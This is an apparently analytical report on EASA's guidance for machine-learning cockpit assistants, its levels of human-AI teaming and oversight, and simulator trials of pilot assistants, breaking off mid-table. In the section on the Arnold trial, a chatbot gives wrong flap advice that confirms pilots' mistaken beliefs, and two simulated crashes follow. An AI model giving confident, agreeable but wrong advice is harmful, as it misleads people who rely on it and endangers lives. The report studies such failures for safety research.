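EASA accepted that, with present cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety for extended minimum-crew operations. Its five main concerns did not include workload. They were monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) called the result unsurprising because EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

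In November 2025, EASA removed the section on introducing extended minimum-crew operations from its strategic priorities. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) cites the study as the reason and extends the amended priorities to the end of 2026. EASA planned to complete a full revision around then, for use from 2027. The two-pilot requirement remains, and airlines have no date for a possible change. Airbus was expected to continue its own research, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*.

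EASA has turned its rulemaking to what it calls the "smart cockpit". This would include functions that reduce workload, systems that monitor pilots' performance and alertness, and protection against security threats. EASA wants to see the technology's benefit demonstrated in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews again.

This order is cautious because the second pilot is still there if a new system fails. It could also supply some of the missing evidence. If a monitoring system and a colleague watch the same pilot, researchers can compare which notices drowsiness first and how often each misses it. But good results with two pilots would not be enough to justify removing one, since the second pilot may be correcting the system's mistakes without anyone recording it.

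## EASA's levels of human-AI teaming

An assistant that could do part of a second pilot's work would probably rely on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 2 of a concept paper on this technology, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In it, EASA grades systems by what the machine does and how much authority the person keeps.

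The paper applies to all of aviation, from cockpits to airports, and is not binding. EASA wrote it to show companies early what the agency would probably expect of them, and can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist. It covers only models that the developer freezes before approval, so it excludes systems that keep learning in service.

EASA assigns levels only to AI-based systems, which it defines as systems that contain at least one machine-learning model. A conventional autopilot therefore has no level, even if it can land the aircraft.

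### The six levels

EASA started from a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying out actions. At Level 1, the machine supports the person in the first three. From Level 2, it can also select actions and carry them out, and the level depends on who has authority. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval.

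| Level | What the machine does | Authority of the person | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Predicts where a storm will be in 20 minutes |
| 1B, assistance | Supports decisions | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic actions | Full | Steers along a taxi route that the pilot has approved |
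| 2B, collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and actions | Partial | Shares the flying and the decisions with a single pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions | Limited, after an alert | Flies the cruise alone and calls a resting pilot if necessary |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and actions | None | Lands an aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed |

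The examples for Levels 1B and 2B are EASA's. The others are illustrations.

Four terms in the second column describe what the person can still do:

- **Directed**: the person can monitor the machine's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised**: the person can monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the machine takes some decisions fairly independently. Both keep a shared picture of the situation.
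- **Safeguarded**: the person oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
- **Non-supervised**: nobody is involved, so nobody can override the machine.

Suppose an aircraft has to fly around a storm. At Level 2A, the pilot can check the machine's chosen route before the turn and stop the turn at any time. At Level 2B, the machine may choose the route and begin turning while keeping the pilot informed, and the pilot can still stop the turn. At Level 3A, the machine flies around the storm without anyone watching and alerts the pilot only if it finds no safe route.

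The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than the table suggests. EASA first states that the person carries out all the actions at Level 1, but later notes that Level 1 can include automatic actions, which don't affect the classification. EASA also assigns Level 2A to systems that automatically carry out the pilot's decisions. If a pilot accepts a suggested frequency and the system then tunes the radio, a company could defend either level. EASA advises assuming the higher level when in doubt.

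### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA distinguishes sharply between cooperation and collaboration, though the words mean nearly the same in everyday English. Cooperation, which is Level 2A, means that the machine helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal. The machine follows a predefined division of tasks and reports what it is doing. The pilot and the machine don't need a shared picture of the situation, and communication is not essential.

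In collaboration (Level 2B), the pilot and the machine work towards a shared goal and solve problems jointly. They have to share their understanding of the situation and be able to change the strategy and the division of tasks as they go, so communication becomes essential.

In one of EASA's examples of collaboration, the goal is "manage flight profile" and the task is to descend. The machine controls the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. In EASA's scheme, a task can pass between the pilot and the machine, but both cannot have it at the same time.

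The crew of Asiana 214 believed they had a similar arrangement at San Francisco. The pilot flying controlled the pitch and expected the autothrottle to hold the speed, but nobody noticed that it had stopped doing so. The two tasks are also hard to separate, because raising the nose slows the aircraft. A machine responsible for speed would have to compensate for the pilot's pitch changes, and at some point it would run out of thrust.

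EASA uses two more terms for the division of work. The allocation scheme is the complete set of tasks that either member could be given. The allocation pattern is the subset that the machine has at a particular moment, and it can change during a flight. For a system that manages altitude, the scheme might include the flaps, the thrust, the horizontal control surfaces and the autopilot's target altitude. In cruise, the machine might only monitor and manage speed. In the initial climb, it might also have the flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude.

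The scheme for allocating tasks is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At 2A the pattern is predefined, so an airline can teach its pilots in advance who does what in each phase of flight. At 2B the pattern is dynamic, so training can only teach pilots how they and the machine agree on changes. During the flight, the pilot also has to know which pattern applies, which is the old difficulty of knowing the current mode, with more possible combinations.

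### Classifying a landing assistant

Suppose a manufacturer develops a landing assistant that uses cameras and a machine-learning model, and adds functions over several versions.

1. The assistant finds the runway in haze and outlines it on a display. It augments what the pilot sees, so it is at Level 1A.
2. It also predicts where the aircraft will touch down. EASA counts prediction as augmentation, so the assistant stays at 1A.
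3. It recommends either landing or going around. This supports a decision, and the assistant moves to 1B. It would be at the same level if it offered ten options or only two.
4. The pilot decides to land, and the assistant extends the flaps and sets the speeds. It is now at 2A, because it carries out a course of action automatically, even though the pilot made the decision.
5. At decision height, typically 200 feet above the ground, the assistant decides by itself whether to land or go around. It stays at 2A as long as the pilot fully monitors it and can override it.
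6. The assistant and the pilot discuss the approach. When the wind changes, the assistant offers to take over the speed, and it makes some decisions without waiting for approval. It is now at 2B.
7. The assistant flies the whole approach while the pilot does something else, and alerts the pilot only if safety requires it. This is Level 3A.
8. Nobody is able to override the assistant, which makes it Level 3B.

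In the fifth version, the level depends heavily on the pilot's right to intervene, which would be hard to exercise. An airliner descending at 700 feet per minute takes about 17 seconds to reach the ground from 200 feet. In that time the pilot would have to see what the assistant had decided, judge whether it was right and, if not, act early enough for the aircraft to respond. EASA's definition requires only that the pilot be able to monitor and intervene. The manufacturer would have to test separately whether pilots would do so in time.

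### Why the level does not change in flight

A system keeps one level, set by the most advanced thing it can do when interacting with the pilot. If an airline bought the fifth version and its pilots used it only to outline the runway, the system would still be Level 2A.

EASA contrasts this with scales of automation, on which a system can move up and down during a flight or after a failure. EASA's own levels help determine which objectives the developer must meet, and the developer has to meet them before anyone knows how pilots will use the system. If levels were based on typical use, a manufacturer could avoid the objectives for a function that pilots seldom needed, and such functions often matter most in an emergency.

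The fixed level also avoids part of the FAA's objection to levels of cockpit automation, which is that pilots switch functions on and off in combinations that have no natural order. But it doesn't help the pilot work out what the machine is doing at a given moment. It also doesn't measure danger. An assistant at Level 1A that outlined the wrong runway could cause a worse accident than one at Level 2A that steered too slowly on a taxiway. EASA deals with severity separately, through assurance levels.

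Companies should classify a system by the high-level tasks it shares with the pilot, and EASA warns against classifying its smaller functions separately. For example, the first version of the landing assistant might choose automatically between two cameras. Nobody supervises that choice, so engineers who classified it by itself could assign a simple display aid to Level 3B.

### Explanations and a shared picture

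EASA bases its human factors objectives on these definitions. Before addressing these objectives, a company has to describe who will use the system, what training and skills it assumes they have, and which goals and tasks they will share with the machine. It also writes a concept of operations, which describes step by step how people will use the system, including when it does not perform as expected. EASA expects companies to involve user representatives from planning through certification and to document their involvement.

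The objectives mostly describe what the machine should be able to do. EASA suggests some ways of meeting them but does not regard these as definitive, so a manufacturer would have to agree on the evidence with the regulator. For a cockpit, much of that evidence would probably come from simulator trials like those used for paragraph 25.1302.

EASA wants the AI system to give pilots understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it reached a result. The developer decides which outputs need an explanation and how detailed it should be, based on the task, the situation and the pilot's expertise. Pilots should be able to ask for more detail. An engineer may want to know which parts of an image influenced a model, but a pilot on approach needs to know that the assistant can no longer detect the runway.

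The time available limits what an explanation can contain. At a normal speaking rate, 40 words take about 16 seconds, almost as long as the aircraft takes to descend from 200 feet to the runway. The landing assistant would therefore have to explain most of its reasoning before decision height, or in training, and use only a few words afterwards.

To show that the explanations work, developers have to establish that they match what the model did, because a plausible but false reason could persuade a pilot to accept a wrong decision. Trials also have to show that pilots use the explanations to tell good outputs from bad ones. If pilots accept both more readily when given explanations, the explanations have made oversight worse. A questionnaire asking pilots whether they found the explanations helpful would not reveal this.

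EASA's teaming objectives begin with the machine's own representation of the situation, which it should use to support the pilot's awareness and, for collaboration, to help the two maintain shared awareness. EASA acknowledges that such systems have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and says it refers to shared awareness for ease of reading.

A useful test would stop the simulator at an unexpected moment, ask the pilot about the aircraft's state and what the machine will do next, and compare the answers with the machine's data. The trial also has to compare the answers and the data with the true situation, because a pilot and an assistant relying on the same faulty sensor could agree and both be wrong. On Lion Air 610, for example, the captain's false angle-of-attack reading reached both the displays and MCAS.

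### Disagreement, speech and mistakes

EASA also wants a collaborating machine to recognise when a pilot's strategy is poor, propose a better one with reasons, and accept the decision if the pilot rejects it. In an abnormal situation, the machine should share its diagnosis, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. It should also be able to ask the pilot for a cross-check, and either should be able to propose a new division of tasks.

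Evidence for this requires scenarios where the machine is right and others where it is wrong. In a trial with only good advice, a pilot would do well by always agreeing. Handovers need separate tests, because a task can be left with neither member. If the machine offers to take over speed control and the pilot answers with a vague "okay" while talking to a controller, observers should check whether the pilot and the machine now assign responsibility for the speed to the same member.

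If a system uses spoken language, EASA wants it to acknowledge what the pilot intends and to detect and resolve possible misunderstandings. It should not interfere with the pilot's other conversations or activities. The manufacturer would have to test it with different accents, cockpit noise, stress and several people speaking at once. Even if the system misunderstood only 1 instruction in 100, a flight with 50 instructions would have about a 40% chance of at least one misunderstanding, so the trial has to show how many misunderstandings the pilot and the system catch.

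EASA's objectives on errors resemble paragraph 25.1302(d). The design should make errors less likely, tolerate them, help detect them, and tell the pilot about them. EASA also includes errors from poor coordination between the person and the machine.

A system that watches for pilots' errors must not give too many false warnings. Suppose it checks 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. It catches 95% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It would then give about 29 warnings, about 20 of them false. Pilots might reasonably begin to ignore such a system, so the manufacturer would have to measure false warnings as well as errors caught, over enough flights for pilots to form habits.

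Failure management covers faults in the machine. The system should diagnose the failure, give the pilot the relevant information, propose a solution and help carry it out. This objective might have helped on Air France 447, where the computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds but the alert screen listed only the consequences. It is less useful when a model gives a wrong answer although nothing in the system has failed, for example when the landing assistant confidently outlines a taxiway instead of the runway. The manufacturer would have to plant such errors in a trial and count how many the pilots notice.

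### Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot

EASA invented a virtual co-pilot called Proxima to illustrate collaboration at Level 2B. It shares goals and tasks with the human pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, and the two speak in ordinary language. Proxima monitors the pilot's actions and the displays, and adjusts its help to match. It uses sensors and cameras to estimate the pilot's workload and detect incapacitation. It also monitors radio and data messages and the aircraft's path, and can intervene where appropriate.

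Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 11,000 feet and the pilot selects 10,000. A conventional autopilot would descend to 10,000 feet, but Proxima would have heard the instruction and could ask the pilot to check the altitude, as a human colleague might. Proxima could also offer to handle the radio if the pilot were busy with a technical problem.

Proxima therefore addresses most of the functions that, according to the European study of reduced crews, a replacement for the second pilot would need, including cross-checks, shared work and monitoring for incapacitation. But EASA describes these abilities without showing that anyone can build them. The study, published a year after Issue 2, found no instrument that could detect every form of impairment.

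Incapacitation is also a problem for the classification, because Level 2 requires a pilot who can oversee the machine and intervene. If Proxima detected that the only pilot aboard had collapsed and then landed the aircraft, nobody in the cockpit could do either. EASA sets a system's level by its highest capability, so Proxima would be at Level 3 throughout every flight, even if it never had to make such a landing. A manufacturer could avoid this by giving the emergency landing to a separate system without machine learning, which would have no level.

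### From guidance to rules

EASA has published its guidance in stages and has begun to turn it into formal requirements.

| Document | Date | Levels covered | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 1 | December 2021 | 1 | Refined in Issue 2 |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Published as non-binding guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | 1 and 2 | Comments closed in February 2026, decision planned for 2027 |
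| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | 0 to 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Not known | Not among the documents that EASA listed in September 2026 |

The rulemaking responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

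The Act does not impose these duties on aircraft manufacturers directly. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. According to EASA's page for NPA 2025-07, the proposal contains detailed specifications for the fields of aviation that Article 108 identifies and a framework that EASA could later extend to other fields.

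The most relevant part for pilots is a specification on human-centred design. It covers explanations, shared awareness, changes in the division of tasks, and error management, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules. The draft rules therefore include the main ideas of the 2024 human-factors objectives. Companies that may have to follow the rules helped write them. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and Amazon in the rulemaking group, along with the FAA.

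NPA 2025-07 is general and would not by itself add anything to CS-25. The second proposal is supposed to adapt the framework to the rules for each field, such as airworthiness and flight operations, but its timing is uncertain. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) divides the work into four parts, with further consultations in the first and last quarters of 2026 and completion dates in 2027 and 2028. But EASA (2026) did not mention a second proposal when it described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September. A manufacturer designing a cockpit assistant therefore knows the general framework but not yet how it will fit with paragraphs such as 25.1302.

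Since EASA wrote its first proposal, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has also amended both the Act and the basic aviation law. According to its introduction, a system intended solely to assist users, or for convenience, does not fulfil a "safety function". A manufacturer might therefore argue that a tool for suggesting radio frequencies is not a safety component, although the Act's original definition also included components whose failure endangers people. The argument would probably matter less in aviation than elsewhere, because EASA's concept paper applies to any airborne system whose improper functioning would reduce safety, whatever its purpose.

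Other criticism concerns methods and cost. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a step-by-step process from EASA's initial analysis of a system to the assurance of its model, and tries it on a collision-avoidance system. The need for such a process suggests that EASA's objectives are hard to meet in practice. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports industry concern that compliance costs could slow development. EASA acknowledged in 2024 that the technology might not yet be good enough to meet some of the agency's objectives.

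### Level 0 and Level 3

Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends EASA's guidance to advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

EASA's new Level 0 covers systems that gather and analyse information without any interaction with a person or link to a decision. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, Level 0 differs from Level 1 only in its lack of direct contact with a user.

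Contact with the user is a risky criterion if engineers apply it too narrowly. The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX fed data to computers, yet a false reading still moved the stabiliser and produced several conflicting alerts. A machine-learning model in the same position might look like Level 0 if engineers considered it alone. Level 0 also requires that a system have no link to a decision, which should exclude the model, but only if engineers trace where its output goes.

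For Level 3, mefby describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with the wording of that article, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". EASA could answer that people still design the overseeing system, set its limits and review its records. A machine can also respond in a fraction of a second and does not get drowsy. But it can apply only the limits its designers thought of and cannot improvise as a pilot can.

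### Whether "team" is the right word

At Level 2, EASA holds the person using the system accountable for the operation and considers existing accountability arrangements unaffected. At Level 2B, however, that person has only partial authority. For example, while the pilot was dealing with a sick passenger, a virtual co-pilot might turn to avoid a storm and steer into worse weather. The pilot could have stopped the turn but never approved it, and would still be accountable for it.

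Critics of the word "team" can point out that a human first officer in the same position would also have to answer for the decision. First officers can lose their licences and are aboard if the aircraft crashes. A machine has nothing at stake and cannot be disciplined or blamed. Calling it a team member could also encourage pilots to trust it as they would a colleague, particularly if it speaks fluently.

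Members of a team can have unequal responsibility, though. A captain answers for the whole flight even though the first officer makes some of the decisions. The machine bears no responsibility, but manufacturers and airlines can be held to account as well as pilots. The Paris court of appeal, for example, convicted both Airbus and Air France over Flight 447. Calling the pilot and the machine a "team" also reminds designers that a machine that makes decisions has to keep its partner informed. Woods and Sarter made a similar argument in the 1990s when they treated people and automation as a single system.

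EASA seems to have narrowed its use of the term "human-AI teaming". In Issue 2, EASA called all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming". In its September 2026 paper, it called that level "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", and mefby's summary of Proposed Issue 03 links teaming only to Level 2B. The narrower use makes sense, since a Level 2A system that sets the flaps when the pilot decides to land is closer to a tool than a teammate.

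The more serious weakness is that EASA doesn't say how well the team has to perform. The level records who may decide, and the objectives list what the machine should be able to do, but neither sets a standard for the pilot and machine together, such as how many wrong altitudes they must catch. A virtual co-pilot could explain itself clearly, share its picture of the situation and accept corrections, yet it and the pilot might still miss errors that two human pilots would have caught. EASA told the authorities in September 2026 that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that they ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Answering that requires observing pilots using the assistants.

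## Simulator trials of pilots working with AI assistants

Since 2024, researchers have tested several AI assistants with pilots, mostly in simulators and often with European Union funding. To judge how well a pilot and an assistant work together, they need to know how good the decisions were and how many errors the pilot caught, including the assistant's. Most results so far concern workload, trust and opinions. These affect whether pilots will accept an assistant, but pilots can like one that makes their decisions worse.

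### HAIKU: startle and diversions

The European HAIKU project developed two cockpit assistants. One, called FOCUS, helps a single pilot recover from startle. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a machine-learning model detects startle from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. FOCUS also tracks the pilot's gaze, compares it with what the emergency procedure requires, and highlights a display the pilot has overlooked. The pilot stays in charge and can switch FOCUS off.

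In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) evaluated the assistant with five qualified pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. This version also varied the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing. The pilots considered it a valuable addition. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that FOCUS helped startled airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly in two simulations involving a lightning strike. Startle usually passes after about 20 seconds anyway, so establishing that FOCUS helped requires a comparison with unaided pilots.

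The other assistant, COMBI, helps a two-pilot crew choose a new airport when weather closes both the destination and the planned alternative. It suggests up to three airports, taking account of fuel, runways, maintenance contracts and passengers' onward travel, and the crew can question its choices. Crews can need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport, while COMBI's calculation takes less than one minute. This saves time, but it doesn't mean the crew will choose better. In the A350 trial described earlier, some pilots chose Lisbon because they had missed a notice that it was closed. An assistant without that notice could also suggest Lisbon.

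### SafeTeam: predicting an unstable approach

The SafeTeam project published much more detailed results. Its assistant predicts whether an approach will be unstable, meaning that below 1,000 feet the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not yet set up for landing. The trial's rules required pilots to go around if their approach was unstable. The assistant makes its prediction four nautical miles from the runway. If it predicts an unstable approach, it shows "STABILIZE" in yellow on the pilot's main display.

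Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, tested an AI assistant with five pilots from three airlines, who flew simulated approaches to Munich. Some approaches were routine. In others, a controller asked the pilot to keep up speed or offered a shortcut, which left less time to slow down. Each type of approach had two similar versions, one for each of two parallel runways, and the researchers chose at random which version a pilot would fly with the assistant. This let them compare similar approaches without having the pilot repeat an approach.

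| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | 8 of 24 |
| Go-arounds on those 8 approaches | 1 |
| Unstable approaches that the model predicted | 1 of 8 |
| False alerts on the 16 stable approaches | 1 |
| Pilots' rating of their own situation awareness, from 1 to 11 | 9.6 with the assistant, 8.2 without |
| Pilots' rating of their workload, from 0 to 20 | 7.9 with the assistant, 6.5 without |

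The difference in awareness was statistically significant, but the difference in workload was not. The model's detections cover all 24 approaches because the researchers also ran the model in the background when the pilots had no assistant.

The model had detected 53% of unstable approaches in its original tests, which used data from the A320 family. The simulator represents a Dornier 728, a smaller jet with a lower approach speed. In an earlier check, the researchers had the simulator's autopilot follow 88 unstable approaches recorded by an airline, and the model predicted only 21. They then adjusted the speed signal and the alert threshold. One detection out of eight is too small a sample to show whether these adjustments helped, because it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 0.3% and 53%.

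Beller and colleagues conclude that the trial supports a benefit for go-around decisions, but the evidence is thin. It consists of interviews and a single go-around, by a pilot who was already leaning towards it when the message appeared. The awareness ratings are also hard to interpret. The model raised only two alerts in the trial, so the pilots saw no message on at least 10 of the 12 rated approaches with the assistant. They may have taken the lack of a message to mean that nothing was wrong, which would have been a mistake on any unstable approach the model missed.

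The pilots' main complaint was timing. Four nautical miles from the runway, an aircraft on a normal descent path is about 1,300 feet up and reaches the 1,000-foot limit some 20 seconds later. One pilot wanted the alert at six miles. Another said that a late message could tempt a pilot to try to save the approach, and that a false one could make a busy pilot search for a nonexistent problem. The pilots also wanted the assistant to name the problem, such as excessive speed.

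SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports that pilots in the project's focus groups had said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do. In the simulator, however, pilots continued seven of the eight unstable approaches. Some may not have noticed the problem, while others may have considered it brief and under control, a common reason for continuing. An assistant that detects instability better would help the first group but not necessarily the second.

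### JARVIS, DARWIN and other trials

Two larger trials could provide better evidence. One tested AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's assistant, which Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing. AIR-DA follows the pilots' radio conversations during taxiing and take-off, supports decisions in cruise and helps to prepare for landing. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, 21 commercial pilots flew three flight phases in autumn 2025, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust. They were still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial.

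In the United States, 24 Air Force test pilot students flew a real Learjet 25 with and without an AI copilot. FlightGlobal reported that the researchers wanted to measure how the software affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of ambiguous failures, but results were still pending. The researchers tried the more dangerous scenarios, such as cascading failures, in a simulator at Stanford University. Test pilots may catch more of an assistant's mistakes than airline pilots would.

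The DARWIN project has made the strongest claim. DLR's project summary, *DARWIN*, states that flight trials confirmed that the digital co-pilot can reduce workload, improve situation awareness and safely support flights with reduced crews, but it gives no figures. Even a large reduction in workload would not justify the claim about reduced crews, because EASA's main concerns about them are other issues, such as cross-checks and drowsiness.

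The same applies to two other German studies. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a remote human one, and the researchers saw great potential for reducing workload. DLR (2025) also tested a display for dividing tasks between the pilot and the automation, and reported that it could be a valuable aid if pilots could use it flexibly.

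### A chatbot that contributed to two crashes

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether pilots survived in a simulated Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers randomly gave each of 23 volunteers, most of them private pilots, one of two assistants. LISA, the researchers' own system, monitors the flight, compares it with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The other, a chatbot based on the 2024 language model Claude 3 Opus, had access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material and responded only when asked.

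Both scenarios took place at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in extreme heat and with a fully loaded aircraft. In the first, the engine did not deliver full power, and the only correct response was to abandon the take-off. In the second, the pilot had to climb to 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. The wind favoured a runway that led towards a canyon, and the correct flap setting was the opposite of what most pilots learn in training aircraft. Pilots had two attempts at this scenario.

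| Scenario | Succeeded with LISA | Succeeded with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak engine | 80% | 0% |
| Climb over the mountains | 100% | 36% |

These differences are too large to attribute to chance, even with so few pilots. Their cause is less clear because the trial had no group without an assistant. In the second scenario, nine of the eleven pilots in the chatbot group did not use the chatbot, so their results come closest to those of unaided pilots. The other two asked it about the flaps, received a wrong setting that confirmed what they already believed, and crashed.

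The scenarios also suited LISA, because the researchers modelled them on real accidents and LISA draws on accident reports. It warned pilots about the dangerous runway and reminded them to set the flaps, so a pilot who followed its advice had much of the solution. The trial therefore shows that timely, correct warnings can prevent pilots' mistakes. It did not test whether pilots would notice a wrong warning from LISA. One pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice and afterwards blamed it for not preventing the accident.

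This trial is better evidence of what pilots do with a chatbot than of how often a current one would give wrong advice, because newer language models have replaced the one it tested. Most of the pilots stopped using the chatbot, and those who relied on it had no quick way to tell that it was wrong.

### Trust and preference

Trusting an assistant more helps only when the assistant is right. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of an assistant, one of which gave pilots more information about how it worked. The more transparent version did not necessarily raise trust, but it helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate.

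A comparison can also separate the effect of a particular function from the effect of having any help. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant that adjusts its guidance to the pilot's mental state during preflight tasks in virtual reality. The researchers compared it with a baseline and with guidance that varied at random. If pilots did as well with the random guidance, any improvement over the baseline could not be credited to measuring their mental state.

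Surveys measure only what people think they would accept. EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7, and about two thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Respondents also worried that people would lose skills if AI took over their tasks.

### Automation bias

The most useful experiments on how pilots respond to an assistant's mistakes are more than 20 years old. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

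For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not loading a new altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. In a separate event, a message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown.

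In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flying task, with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

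Whether such an aid helps depends on how often it fails. Suppose that people with the aid catch 99.9% of the events it reports and 59% of those it misses, and that people without it catch 97% of all events. The aid helps only if it misses fewer than about 7% of events. SafeTeam's model missed 47% of unstable approaches even in its original tests. An aid that misses that many events could still help with a task that people do badly on their own, but the researchers would first have to measure how well people do that task unaided.

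In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-pilot crews made automation bias errors too, and they detected no benefit from a second pilot. Training about the bias and on-screen reminders to check the automation had no measurable effect either.

Recent trials have added examples of automation bias but few measurements. In the trial by Arnold and colleagues, wrong flap advice led to commission errors. The new element is that a chatbot can use fluent language to agree with a pilot's mistaken belief. SafeTeam warned that controllers might come to rely too much on its air traffic control assistant, particularly under high workload, and called for formal monitoring. The mistakes by SafeTeam's cockpit assistant and the chatbot were accidental, so the researchers could not control their number or timing.

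### Crew alone, assistant alone and both together

To find out whether a crew and an assistant do better together than either does alone, researchers need three groups: crews without the assistant, the assistant without a crew, and crews with the assistant. All three must face the same scenarios, and the assistant must be wrong in some of them. Experts should decide beforehand which responses are acceptable.

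Suppose researchers test a diversion assistant on 100 scenarios, and it chooses a suitable airport in 90 of them. The table gives invented results.

| Group | Correct in the 90 scenarios where the assistant is right | Correct in the 10 where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews alone | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Assistant alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Crews with the assistant | 86 | 2 | 88 |

The assistant raised the crews' success from 80% to 88%, but it did better alone, because the crews rejected four of its good suggestions and corrected only two of its bad ones. A trial without the assistant-alone group would have shown only the improvement. Crews without the assistant solved seven of the ten scenarios in which it was wrong, so its advice misled the crews who had it in at least five of them. These crews would therefore be a weak safeguard against this assistant's mistakes.

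The total also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Researchers have to include more of its mistakes in a trial than pilots would meet in service, because otherwise they would see too few to learn much, and then adjust the total to the real error rate. If the assistant were wrong in 1 real diversion out of 100, crews with the assistant would be right about 95% of the time and the assistant alone 99%. The assistant alone still might not be safer, because its rare mistakes could include choosing a runway too short to land on, while the crews might mostly err by choosing airports with poor onward connections. Researchers should therefore count severe errors separately.

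None of the pilot trials described here had all three groups. SafeTeam's came closest. Beller and colleagues had approaches with and without the assistant and also scored the model by itself, but eight unstable approaches and one go-around were too few to compare the three. HAIKU planned to cover two. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a report on the accuracy of the project's models and of the result after a person intervenes. In the 1999 experiment with students, the aid's own score followed from its programming. It scored zero on the events it failed to report, so the team did better than the aid on those events, but much worse than people alone.

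For some assistants, the researchers also have to define what "alone" means. SafeTeam's assistant cannot fly the aircraft, so they would have to assume, for example, that every alert leads to an automatic go-around. In this trial, that rule would have produced one necessary go-around, one unnecessary go-around and landings from seven of the eight unstable approaches. The pilots also landed from seven of the eight.

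### Why a few dozen pilots are not enough

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that pilots miss no more than 1 in 1,000 of an assistant's dangerous errors. It plants one error in each pilot's flight, and every pilot catches it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that all n pilots catch their errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large.

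| Pilots, none of whom misses the error | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
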